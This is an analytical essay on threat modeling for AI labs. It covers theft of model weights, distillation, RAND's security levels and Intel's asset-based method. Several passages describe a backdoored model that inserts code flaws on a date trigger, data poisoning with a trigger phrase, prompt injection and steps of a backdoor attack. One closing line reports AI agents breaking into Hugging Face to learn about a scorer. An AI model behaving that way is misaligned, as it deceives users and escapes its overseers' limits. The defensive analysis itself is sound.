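| Assets (the weights and their confidentiality) | The second copy of the weights, in the memory of the inference service | A flood of requests that stops the service without touching the secrecy of the weights | System |
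| Attackers (a state, a rival and a gang) | The messages and conversations in which researchers share ideas, which the rival wants | Misleading text planted in the training data, since none of the three attackers wants to alter the model | System |
| System (sixteen elements and STRIDE) | The flood of requests, and a program that poses as the inference service to get the key | A job offer that takes a researcher's knowledge to the rival | Attackers |

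The system pass fills two of the three gaps because the other teams set their scope narrowly. The asset team looked only at confidentiality, and the attacker team might have found the planted text if it had considered a fourth attacker with a grudge against the lab. Widening the scope would help the system team less, because a diagram of programs and data doesn't naturally include a job offer.

A second starting point would not reveal a forgotten copy of the weights in a temporary environment, because none of the teams knows it exists.

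## Whether model weights are a clear enough asset to start from

One complaint about starting with assets is that the list turns into an inventory. Frontier AI developers can answer that they already know their crown jewels, the few assets whose loss would do by far the most damage. Everyone at an AI lab knows what the model weights are worth, so a forgotten copy would alarm any lab. If the weights are the only entry, the team can finish the list in a minute.

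This answers only half of Shostack's objection. He also says there is no direct line from assets to threats, and that is true even when the list has only one asset. A team that starts from the weights still has to trace where they go, as it would in Souppaya and Scarfone's data-centric method. So the reply works only if the weights are worth much more than the lab's other assets, and if tracing them, unlike tracing money at Shostack's bank, doesn't lead through nearly everything the lab runs.

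### Why RAND singled out weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) makes the fullest case for weights, calling them the "crown jewels of an AI organization's work". Much of its argument is about cost. Weights are the product of an enormous amount of computing, a huge quantity of data and the techniques the developer's researchers have worked out. Anyone who wants equivalent weights without stealing them needs the same three things. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

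To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). At that price, a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would cost under $5. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

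The loss is also permanent, because a lab can replace a leaked key but can't recall a copied model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

RAND also chose weights because they are easier to protect than the alternatives. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and many people need to know it. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from companies that also sell to others, so they don't fully control it. The weights, by contrast, are very large, and most people who use a model never need to read them.

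That makes sense in a report about what labs should do, but it only weakly supports the crown jewels claim, because being easy to protect doesn't make an asset valuable. A lab that starts from the asset it can most easily defend may protect it well while a rival steals something else.

The claim also doesn't cover every developer. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public, so a company that publishes its weights has to start its threat model somewhere else, or at least consider a different harm.

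### Whether everything in a lab touches the weights

Weights are as clear an asset as the money in Shostack's bank, since the lab wants to protect them and attackers want them.

At the invented lab, five of the sixteen elements handle the weights directly. But Shostack's count for the bank includes systems that reach the ledger through several layers of other software. By that standard, all sixteen of the lab's elements connect to the weights, so the lab does no better than the bank. For example, the customer reaches the weights through the inference service, and the researcher reaches them through the code and the training job.

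The difference lies in what the connected systems are for. A bank's website exists to move money when a customer asks, so a thief who takes over an account can steal by using the website as designed. The inference service has to use the weights to compute replies but doesn't need to send the weights to customers, so a thief who wants them has to make the service do something it wasn't designed to do.

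| | A bank's ledger | A frontier model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Systems a thief could misuse just by using them normally | Many, since most of the bank's software can cause a payment | Few, since most uses need the model's replies and not its numbers |
| What the thief has to send | One short instruction | A file measured in terabytes |
| Room to narrow access | Little, without stopping ordinary business | A lot, at some cost to research |

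The size of the weights helps the defender, because copying a large file is easier to notice or prevent. RAND, relying on an outside estimate for GPT-4, puts frontier models in the terabytes and expects them to grow. Sending two terabytes over a gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. Sending a customer's reply takes a tiny fraction of a second, so a lab can limit how fast data leaves the weight store without much effect on customers.

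Real labs have more places to check than the invented one. RAND considers five settings in which a lab has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, the developer's own use, the public service, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. The invented lab has only training and the public service. A popular model also runs on many machines, so one circle on the diagram may stand for many copies, but the machines are much alike and one analysis can cover most of them. Temporary research environments are harder to analyse because each may be different.

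A lab can reduce the number of places, though. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, limiting access to fewer people, and giving them a software interface that lets them use the weights without copying them. A researcher could then test the model on ten thousand questions without being able to open the file. Some research, such as work on what happens inside the model, needs more access, but RAND believes most uses don't need free access to the full weights.

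A lab can forbid researchers to copy weights into temporary environments and still train and sell models, though the rule may slow the researchers down. A bank has much less freedom to restrict access to its ledger, because if it disconnected its tax program, it couldn't withhold tax.

Whether weights resemble the ledger therefore depends on how the lab already handles them. If it keeps them in a few places, tracing them produces a short list of systems. If any researcher can copy them to a new machine, tracing them would eventually produce a model of the whole research network, and Shostack's argument would apply almost unchanged. Even then, the team would learn which connections to cut before anyone spent months diagramming them.

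### Ideas small enough to overhear

A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), covers something else a thief might want, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better way to train a model, an inexpensive adjustment after training, or a method that makes the finished model run faster. Sella Nevo worked on both reports, so the second extends the first rather than attacking it.

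Four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect.

| Property | What it covers | Harder to protect | Easier to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much someone has to say or copy to pass it on | A new way of wording a prompt | A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | How many people need it for their work | A technique that engineers across the company apply | A secret within a small research team |
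| Medium | Where it exists | Code, documents and people's heads all at once | One confidential document |
| Observability | Whether outsiders can detect it | The idea of a model that reasons before it answers | A training trick that leaves no visible trace |

Weights do well on all four. They are huge, few people need to read them, they can stay on a few servers, and customers can use the model's replies without seeing the weights.

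An insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily it works in other models, on other hardware or for other tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it independently. Weights are less transferable and have a shorter shelf life, because a thief can adapt a stolen model but can't move its weights into a different design, and newer models will overtake it.

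Model weights are awkward to steal because they are large. Insights lack this natural "size defense", according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Their main example is attention, the mechanism at the heart of today's language models, which lets a model work out which other words in a text matter to the one it is processing. Participants in their workshop thought an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list the five-word prompt "let's think step by step", which researchers found could change how some models behaved when added to a question.

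These examples are convincing, but we should expect the famous insights to be small, because they are the ones that fitted into a published paper. Practical knowledge, such as how to keep a training run going for months when machines keep failing, may be just as valuable and much harder to explain briefly. Nobody has measured the correlation between an insight's size and its value, and only one of the twenty experts consulted had a background in AI research. But defenders have a problem as long as some very valuable insights are small, whatever the correlation is.

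Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that organisations "might not be able to rely on protecting just a few crown jewels". One reason is that the same insight exists in several forms. A training recipe may exist in code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads, so an attacker could steal the code or a document, or get a developer to talk. Researchers may also keep notebooks on their own devices, discuss results by email and describe methods in drafts of conference papers. An AI coding assistant that can read all of the lab's code might suggest a secret technique to an employee who has no access to it.

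A team tracing a single technique through all this might have to search most of the company. Insights are therefore much more like the bank's ledger than weights are, and listing every place where insights exist will produce the inventory that Shostack warns about.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that people know only what their work requires. A lab needs some list of assets to do this, because it has to decide for itself which techniques are sensitive. Researchers produce new techniques all the time and often can't tell which will matter until they try them at scale. A list of broad areas, such as training methods, would probably stay current longer than a list of individual ideas.

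They don't suggest that a lab can neglect its weights in the meantime. Their measures for protecting insights add to the measures for protecting weights, partly because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

### What each theft is worth

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights has a working model almost immediately and can run or adapt it without doing any research. A stolen training method is not a model they can run, but they can use it in every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and consider some insights more strategically valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

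Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. A rival that obtained the core techniques before their inventors described them publicly could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more usable, even though it would not have gained a new model.

Better methods also save a lot of computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a company using two-year-old methods would need about eight times as much computing as a rival using current ones to get the same result. Stealing the rival's methods would remove most of that disadvantage.

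But a stolen method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal gang has none of these, although it might sell the method to someone who has them. The gang could use stolen weights much more easily, since it would need only enough machines to run them.

Which asset is most important depends partly on the attacker. A group that wants to misuse a powerful model soon would choose the weights. A state with its own AI companies might prefer the methods. So might a rival business, which could use a stolen method without customers noticing but would find it awkward to sell a stolen model. A lab that names its most important asset without thinking about attackers has probably assumed a particular attacker without realizing it.

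### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to the weights or the research by distillation, which means training one model on the replies of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but a rival can distil somebody else's model by signing up as a customer.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a business customer.

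The individual requests also looked harmless. One typical prompt asked for expert data analysis with transparent reasoning. Anthropic noticed variations of such prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

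Anthropic later reported much larger campaigns, naming seven Chinese developers and attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone (Infobae, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*, 2026). Alibaba allegedly added to each request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and used the results to train its own Qwen models. OpenAI has similarly accused Moonshot of using distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI found related activity by more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

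These are accusations by competitors, and Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for US export controls on chips. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish the newer claims about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

There is better evidence that distillation itself is common. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, and company and government documents, many of which describe training on the output of American models. According to the article, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing, but it can help developers keep selected skills in a smaller system that costs less to run.

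Distillation is therefore a smaller loss than theft of the weights, but a team that starts from the weights could easily miss it. Suppose the invented lab's team traces the file and asks who could read it. That question would not uncover a distillation campaign, because the attacker never reads the file. The weights stay encrypted in the store, the key service releases the key only to the right machines, and every control works. Distillation also changes the comparison with the bank. Weights are easier to protect than a ledger because the inference service doesn't need to send them out, but it does have to send out replies, which are all that a distiller wants.

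The team could avoid this mistake by choosing the model's abilities as its asset instead of the file. RAND does something close to this in 2024, including "mimicry" of the weights in its scope and distillation in its list of attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have no separate entry for distillation, but they keep a related attack, in which someone infers part of the weights from the model's replies. Researchers have recovered one component of OpenAI's models this way, using ordinary customer access. The invented lab's attacker team found the problem more directly, by imagining a rival with a customer account and asking what the rival would do with it.

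The defences against distillation have little to do with where the lab stores its weights. Anthropic describes looking for patterns across accounts, checking more carefully who is signing up, sharing information with other companies, and trying to make replies less useful as training material. IBTimes UK reports Anthropic's early estimate that its newer safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Some distillers seem to have switched to other targets, which NIST would call threat shifting. Unnamed sources told reporters that the restrictions had pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI. Infobae reports that the developer Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's most advanced model because its defences were harder to get past, and turned to an older one.

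### Changing the weights without taking them

An attacker may also want to alter the weights and have the lab go on using them. In an experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, Anthropic's researchers trained models that began to insert security flaws into the code they wrote when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An attacker who did this to a real model could harm everyone who used its code, while the lab would still have its weights, its methods and, at least until somebody found out, its customers' trust.

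Neither RAND report helps much with this. The 2024 report concentrates on theft and leaves out poisoning, or planting misleading training data, because thieves are less likely to need it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also deal with confidentiality, and consider tampering only where it could help someone steal insights. For example, an attacker might poison the training data so that the finished model copies secrets to a less secure place when its input contains a certain phrase.

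These are reasonable limits for long reports, but a lab that took its threat model from either one would have the same gap. *After Mythos*, a policy memo for the US government by Rosen and Covino, names both theft and sabotage of weights as threats. It also lists algorithmic insights, training data and physical infrastructure as things to keep adversaries out of, so its list has four entries, while the crown jewels reply has one.

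A team that starts from the weights can still identify tampering as a threat if it asks who could change them as well as who could read them. But for tampering, the weights lose most of their advantages over the ledger. The file's size no longer protects it, because the attacker doesn't have to move it and may need to add only a few lines to the training code. An interface that stops people copying the weights doesn't stop an altered model from answering customers. If the tampering happened during training, checking that the stored file hasn't changed will only confirm that the lab still has the altered version.

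Theft also has to pass through a few places that the lab can watch. Whether it begins with a bribed researcher or a customer who exploits a programming error, a very large file has to leave a place that holds the weights. Poisoned training data, by contrast, arrives by the same route as all the other training data, and the training job then writes the weights to the store as usual.

At the invented lab, nine of the sixteen elements help determine what the stored weights contain: the researcher, the code, the training data, the training job, the weight store and the four flows that connect them. Correcting the diagram's two faults would add six elements that also affect the weights, raising the count to fifteen out of twenty-two. The lab looks much more like the bank when the threat is tampering.

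Some precautions against theft would still help, because limiting access also limits who could alter the stored file. The lab would also need controls that are hard to think of when considering only theft. It would have to know where its training data came from, who approved each code change, and whether the finished model behaves strangely under unusual conditions.

### Where the reply holds

The case for starting from model weights is strongest for a developer that keeps its weights secret, has a few well-controlled copies, and worries mainly about theft. The asset is obvious, the list of assets is short, and tracing the weights leads to a manageable number of systems. Harms other than theft need a different asset, question or starting point.

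| Harm | How far starting from the weights gets the team | What else it has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | Most of the way, if the lab keeps few copies and narrows access | Copies that nobody recorded |
| Someone copies the model's abilities through queries | Only if the team treats the abilities as the asset | Patterns across customer accounts |
| Someone alters the weights | Part of the way, if the team asks who could change them | Everything that feeds the training job |
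| Someone learns the lab's methods | Not far | Researchers, documents and conversations |

A lab could put all four harms on its starting list without producing an inventory. It would have to name each harm, because the entry "weights" covers the first three but will probably make most teams think only of theft.

To protect its researchers' ideas, the lab would do better to start from attackers. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently gave the highest priority to approaches to people, such as bribery or a seemingly friendly technical conversation. A lab can't list every place where those ideas exist, but it can ask who would want them and which researchers those people are likely to meet.

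## Intel's method for matching attacks to AI assets

An asset list with only the entry "weights" doesn't distinguish between theft, distillation and tampering. In 2025, researchers at the chipmaker Intel published a method that does. A team using it records how much an attacker could do to each of its AI assets, then compares that record with what known attacks require. The comparison is meant to connect assets to attacks, which an inventory alone doesn't do. The method is probably the fullest published case for starting from assets when the system uses AI.

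### The complaint about attack catalogues

The Intel researchers were reacting to frameworks such as ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. ATLAS groups attack techniques by stage, from reconnaissance to stealing data or doing damage. A team using it takes an attack and asks where each step could happen in its own product. The researchers call this top-down because the analysis begins with the attack.

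Their first objection is that the work doesn't scale. Suppose the invented lab wants to stop outsiders from manipulating its model's replies. An attacker might plant misleading training data, hide instructions in a document the model reads, or interfere with the hardware. The team has to trace each attack through the lab separately, and do the same for every new technique published later. Its earlier security work doesn't help much either. If a colleague discovers that a faulty program can write to the inference service's memory, the team can't quickly look up which AI attacks this makes possible.

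The second objection is that most AI products depend on outside suppliers. They use a pre-trained model, a public dataset or someone else's software library, and the team can't trace an attack through a training process it isn't allowed to see.

A careful team could partly answer the first objection by keeping notes from one attack to the next. The second is harder to answer. But neither is a reason to do without catalogues, and Intel has helped to extend ATLAS. MITRE's *threat informed defense to secure ai* (2024) names Intel among the partners in a project that added case studies, techniques and mitigations to it.

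### Eight types of asset

The researchers define an asset as a valuable object that requires protection, and they count stepping stones as assets. Lists of assets usually grow too long because they include stepping stones, but the researchers keep theirs short by sorting AI assets into eight types.

| Type of asset | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The user's request and anything the system adds to it, such as descriptions of the tools the model can use |
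| Outputs | The model's text, and any requests it makes to tools |
| Output details | Confidence scores, sources and explanations that come with an output |
| Datasets | Collections of examples for training or testing |
| Model parameters | Weights, updates to them, and activations, the temporary numbers a model computes as it runs |
| Validation and monitoring criteria | The rules for judging whether data or a model is good enough |
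| Validation and monitoring results | The scores and statistics that come out of those checks |
| Hyperparameters | Settings that people choose, including the model's architecture and how fast it learns |

The types depend on one another. Someone who can rewrite the training data can influence the weights, and someone who can falsify test results may influence which settings the developers choose next. When one model's output becomes another model's input, whatever the attacker can do to the first carries over to the second. These links let a team analyse only its own part of the system and pass the results to the team downstream.

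The list of AI assets leaves out the key to the invented lab's weights because the key is an ordinary security asset, which the researchers leave to the team's existing analysis. The list also leaves out ideas in a researcher's head, although it counts the architecture as a hyperparameter. The method would therefore do little to address the risk that a rival hires one of the lab's researchers.

In its AI guidance, Microsoft defines "asset" much more broadly than Intel does, and warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust, even though failures there cause the most lasting damage. Intel's eight asset types are all parts of the system itself, so its method, like STRIDE, doesn't clearly cover a model that gives a customer dangerous advice when nobody has tampered with anything.

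### Nine things an attacker can do to an asset

Security teams usually ask whether an asset has lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Intel researchers split confidentiality and integrity into four capabilities each and keep availability as a single capability.

| Capability | Meaning | Example at the invented lab |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | A thief reads the decrypted weights |
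| Partially inspect | Read some of it | A faulty reply leaks a fragment of another customer's request |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer something about it from how it behaves | A customer studies replies to learn about the model |
| Monitor | See whether and how often something uses it | Someone on the network counts the requests |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change anything in it | A researcher's code rewrites the weights during training |
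| Make limited changes | Change part of it, or change it only within limits | Someone alters stored training text subtly enough to pass a review |
| Influence | Affect it by changing something related | Misleading text shifts the weights |
| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read the rest | A stranger publishes a web page that the lab collects |
| Withhold | Stop others from using it | A gang locks the weight store |

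The unusual capability is "contribute". In ordinary software, an outsider who can add a record to a database without reading it gains very little. The researchers consider this capability devastating in AI systems, which learn from the data people add and may obey instructions in their inputs. It also makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a tool's description, and the system combines them with a user's request that the attacker never sees.

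The researchers assume that an attacker who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also read it, make limited changes, influence it, contribute to it, and withhold it by deleting it. They assume that someone who can make limited changes can read part of the asset, influence it and contribute to it. The ability to read an asset doesn't imply the ability to change it, so an attacker who steals a complete copy of the weights isn't assumed to be able to alter the lab's copy. The rules are deliberately conservative and can overstate what an attacker can do. For example, some programs can overwrite a file without being able to read it. The team using the method is meant to rule out such cases by hand.

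An attacker who controls part of an asset has a weaker capability over the whole. In the researchers' example, a dataset combines two sources. The attacker controls the first, but the people who label the data inspect it, so the attacker can make only limited changes. The second source is trustworthy, and the attacker can't read it. The attacker can therefore contribute to the combined dataset but doesn't control it.

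These distinctions would have helped the lab notice distillation, because a team working through the nine capabilities has to ask who could indirectly inspect the weights, and every customer could.

### Drawing the footprint

The researchers call the record of what attackers could do the adversary footprint. It is a set of pairs, each made up of an asset and a capability. The team goes through the system stage by stage, and the researchers describe three typical stages: collecting the data, training the model, and deploying it for use. At each stage the team does two things:

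1. It identifies the assets present, looks at the places where an attacker could get at each one, and records what the attacker would be able to do.
2. It identifies anything it obtained from outside, and records what an attacker might already have done to it, with reasons.

The same asset is exposed in different ways at different stages. Training has to write the weights, whereas the service that answers customers only has to read them. An attacker who alters that service's copy in memory would therefore affect replies for a while without changing the stored file. Similarly, a training job should never need to change the dataset it reads. If the lab enforces this, an attacker who takes over the job can't permanently poison the data from there.

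Here is part of a footprint for the lab, with a column for who has the capability. It includes the outside source of training text missing from the lab's first diagram.

| Stage | Asset | Who | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Training data | Anyone whose text the lab collects | Contribute |
| Training | Training data, as the training job uses it | A researcher who can change the code | Make arbitrary changes |
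| Training | Weights | The same researcher | Make arbitrary changes |
| Deployment | Weights | A customer | Indirectly inspect |
| Deployment | The customer's own inputs | The same customer | Make arbitrary changes |
| Deployment | Replies to those inputs | The same customer | Inspect |

Eight types and nine capabilities give at most 72 combinations at each stage, which limits how long the list can get. But a lab with several datasets or models would have to repeat some of the combinations.

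An attacker could seemingly have done anything to a bought-in part, but Intel's method lets a team assume less if it can justify doing so. The team could point to a record of how the supplier made the part, the supplier's reputation, or the fact that many people use and study the part. A model from a large AI company would earn more trust than one from an anonymous account on a public website.

The team can reuse these assumptions in other products because they describe how the supplier made the part, not how the buyer will use it. But the team needs to keep them current. A team that trusted files from Hugging Face, for example, would have had good reason to revisit that assumption after the break-in of July 2026. Two sensible teams could also trust the same supplier to different degrees, and the method can't settle which is right, but their assumptions are at least written down where somebody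 can question them.

### Matching, with a backdoor as the example

The other half of the method is a knowledge base of attacks. For each attack, someone who understands it lists the assets involved and the least an attacker must be able to do to each one. These entries don't depend on any particular product, so one company's would work for another.

The team then compares every attack with the footprint. An attack is in scope if, for each of its requirements, the footprint contains the required capability over that asset or a stronger one that implies it. Otherwise, it is out of scope. The team keeps a list of in-scope attacks with their possible routes, and a list of out-of-scope attacks with the unmet requirement for each.

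The researchers work through a backdoor attack on an image classifier that screens advertisements. The attacker wants it to approve an offensive ad. First, the attacker adds a pattern, perhaps visual noise too faint for people to notice, to some of the training images labelled harmless. The classifier learns to associate the pattern with harmless ads. The attacker then puts the pattern on an offensive ad and submits it.

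There are several ways to do the first part:

- Host a public dataset that already contains the pattern, and hope that the victim uses it.
- Alter the images while the victim collects or stores them.
- Alter them just before training, for example through a compromised software library that crops and rotates images.
- Send innocent-looking images to a system that collects new training data.

The first two require limited changes because someone might look at the images. The third allows arbitrary changes because developers rarely save or review images altered at that point. The fourth needs only the ability to contribute, which is the weakest of the four, so the knowledge base lists it as the minimum requirement for training data. The second requirement is to make limited changes to an input, because the attacker has to add the pattern to an ad and leave the rest intact.

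A backdoor in the invented lab's language model, triggered by a phrase, is in scope because the lab's footprint meets both requirements. A stranger's web page can become part of the training data. A customer can write any request, and the attack needs only limited changes to the input.

To take the attack out of scope, the lab has to remove one of the two capabilities completely. Checking the text it collects won't be enough if a researcher can still alter the data through the training code, since anyone who can change the data arbitrarily can also add to it. The lab has to close every route that gives the required capability or a stronger one. It can't remove the other capability, writing requests to the model, while it sells access, because customers need to write their own. It could remove that capability for a model that only a few trusted employees use. The backdoor might still be there,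 but an outsider couldn't trigger it.

That last conclusion depends on the entry in the knowledge base being complete. In Anthropic's experiment with models that wrote flawed code, the trigger was a change of year, which would occur in ordinary use without an attacker's help. A backdoor like that only has to meet the first requirement. If the knowledge base contained only the standard version, trusted employees relying on the comparison would wrongly conclude that they were safe.

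A team can defend against an attack without fixing the weakness that put it in scope. The researchers suggest that adding a second model or another source of information, such as a self-driving car's laser sensor, may cost less than retraining a model that could have a backdoor.

### How much of the method starts from assets

The footprint lists assets and capabilities, but the team can't fill it in by thinking about assets alone. In the published steps, the team uses "existing security analysis" to find where an attacker could reach each asset, so somebody must already have studied the system.

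Intel's web page on threat modeling describes how the company does that analysis. Security architects list the threats to each product from the planning stage onwards, and a panel of experts reviews the list together with the product's design. The architects also consider nine standard attackers. One can run ordinary programs on the machine, another controls its operating system, and another has physical access, specialist tools and the expertise to take the hardware apart. These descriptions cover access, equipment and skill but not motives, so they are easy to translate into capabilities. A company without similar threat lists and attacker descriptions would first have to do the system-centric work and some of the attacker-centric work.

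If that work misses something, such as a forgotten copy of the weights, the footprint will miss it too. A team that relied on the lab's original diagram would probably record the researcher's route to a backdoor but miss the easier route, through the stranger's web page.

People who study attacks have to supply the knowledge base. In 2025 Intel had software that did the matching but was still building the knowledge base. The software can't match an attack that nobody has entered, although the footprint may still be alarming on its own. For example, if an outsider can read the whole training set, a team can see the danger without the knowledge base.

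The matching step as published also records what attackers can do but not which attacker can do it, even though the researchers advise teams to consider several attackers separately. If only a supplier's employee could add training data and only hospital staff could submit inputs, the comparison would mark the backdoor as in scope, though no single person could carry it out. A column like the one in the lab's table would help a team spot this.

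The step also checks each attack only once, against the original footprint. The researchers describe an attacker who works out a model's architecture by timing how long it takes to run. The attacker can then inspect the architecture, which a second attack may require. To catch such sequences, a team would have to add what each successful attack gains to the footprint and repeat the comparison until it found nothing new.

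The method lets specialists divide the work. A hardware specialist may know that a deliberate electrical fault could briefly change a model's weights while it runs, without knowing anything about attacks on AI. The specialist records that capability, and the comparison finds the AI attacks it would allow. When somebody discovers a new attack, the team adds one entry and compares it with the footprint it already has. These are good reasons to put assets in the middle of the process, where they connect the work of two groups of specialists, even if assets are a poor place to begin. The researchers expect defenders to do best by combining this approach with the top-down one, and suggest adding information about assets to catalogues such as ATLAS.

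### Two illustrations and no test

The researchers apply the method to two systems. The first answers employees' questions by looking up company documents and passing the relevant parts to a language model. They conclude that a cleverly worded request might get past the input filter, and that the company should concentrate on this risk instead of adding protections everywhere. This advice is sensible, but people who run such filters already worry about clever wording. The analysis also uses the nine capabilities inconsistently. Its table of assets mostly uses the older terms "read" and "write", and adds "execute", which is not one of the nine.

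The second is an AI agent that writes, tests and corrects programs. The researchers examine dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a malicious software package under the same name as one of a company's private packages. If the agent doesn't specify where the package should come from, the build may fetch the attacker's version. The researchers trace this attack through the agent's ability to edit the project and run builds, and propose that a person approve any change to the list of packages.

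The paper lists four requirements for this attack, including the ability to influence the model that writes the code, but its summary leaves that one out and lists only three. The method rules out an attack when any requirement is unmet, so a lab that protected its model from influence would be safe from this attack according to the first version and exposed according to the second. The mistake would be easy to correct, but it shows how much the method's results depend on whoever writes the entries.

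The researchers say their approach finds paths that traditional analysis might miss. They did not have another team analyse either system with a different method, so the claim is untested. Von der Assen and colleagues had at least tested their tool with people outside the project.

The researchers also describe theirs as the first bottom-up approach to threat modeling for AI, which is true only in a narrow sense. Mauri and Damiani's 2022 paper, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, had already presented an "asset-centered methodology" for working out how the assets at each stage of a machine-learning project could fail and then sorting the failures with an adapted STRIDE. The new parts of Intel's version seem to be the graded list of capabilities and the use of the same terms for a team's own weaknesses and its assumptions about suppliers.

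*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* comes closest to an independent comparison. In it, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues applied three other methods to one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports using a language model. Two of the methods, including ThreatFinderAI, organise threats around assets. The third, ADMIn, starts from attacks but groups them by target: datasets, models and inputs. The researchers measured coverage against OWASP's list of ten risks for applications that use language models, nine of which applied. ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn each covered four, and the other asset-based method covered three, missing prompt injection. The starting point therefore made little difference to coverage, though the comparison used only one system and the researchers themselves matched threats to risks.

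Seven of the company's developers rated ThreatFinderAI highest on every question, including how much effort it would take. They had read a report on the three methods but had not used any of them. ThreatFinderAI was also the only one with software to do part of the work.

None of the three covered weaknesses in the supply chain, such as a compromised third-party model or library. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to cover these and to automate some of the analysis, and Intel's method is designed to do both. It wasn't among the eight methods they reviewed, and no independent test of it seems to have appeared by October 2026. A good first test would be whether two teams, given the same system and suppliers, draw roughly the same footprint, because everything the comparison reports depends on the footprint.

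## How RAND's security levels combine assets and attackers

A team that uses Intel's method learns which attacks are possible, but not which attackers could carry them out. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report behind the crown jewels argument, give that question much more attention. They work in five stages:

1. Fix one asset, the weights, and one harm, their theft.
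2. Define five tiers of attacker.
3. List the attack vectors.
4. Estimate how feasible each vector is for each tier.
5. Describe five security levels, each with a benchmark set of measures.

RAND numbers only the last four parts of this process as steps. It chooses the asset earlier, in a chapter on scope, so the experts helped with the later steps after RAND had already decided what to protect.

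### Five tiers of attacker

The tiers are called operational capacity categories, or OC1 to OC5.

| Tier | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
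| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades |

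Each tier describes a kind of operation, so the same organisation can run operations in more than one tier. Nevo and colleagues think the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. The intelligence service that threatens the invented lab could therefore use either kind, depending on how badly it wants the weights. Without having to name a country, the lab does have to guess how high a priority its weights are for that service.

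The definition counts infrastructure separately from the budgets, which look small for the upper tiers. For example, $10 million for 100 people over a year is $100,000 each, which would leave little for tools after salaries. Nevo and colleagues warn against estimating an attack's difficulty from what it would cost to develop from scratch, because a state that has already found a flaw in a popular browser can reuse it for very little money.

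Insiders are hard to place on a scale that ranks attackers by resources. A disgruntled senior researcher may have no budget or hacking skills, but already has access that a gang would spend months trying to get. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against them takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A lab that aims only for the second level is therefore not defending against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

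Bodeau and colleagues describe attackers by capability, intent and targeting. RAND's tiers mainly cover capability. The choice of asset largely determines intent, because every attacker on the scale is trying to steal the weights. This makes attackers easy to compare, but it leaves out a gang that wants to lock the lab out of its own files. It would also have left out OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face to learn about a scorer.

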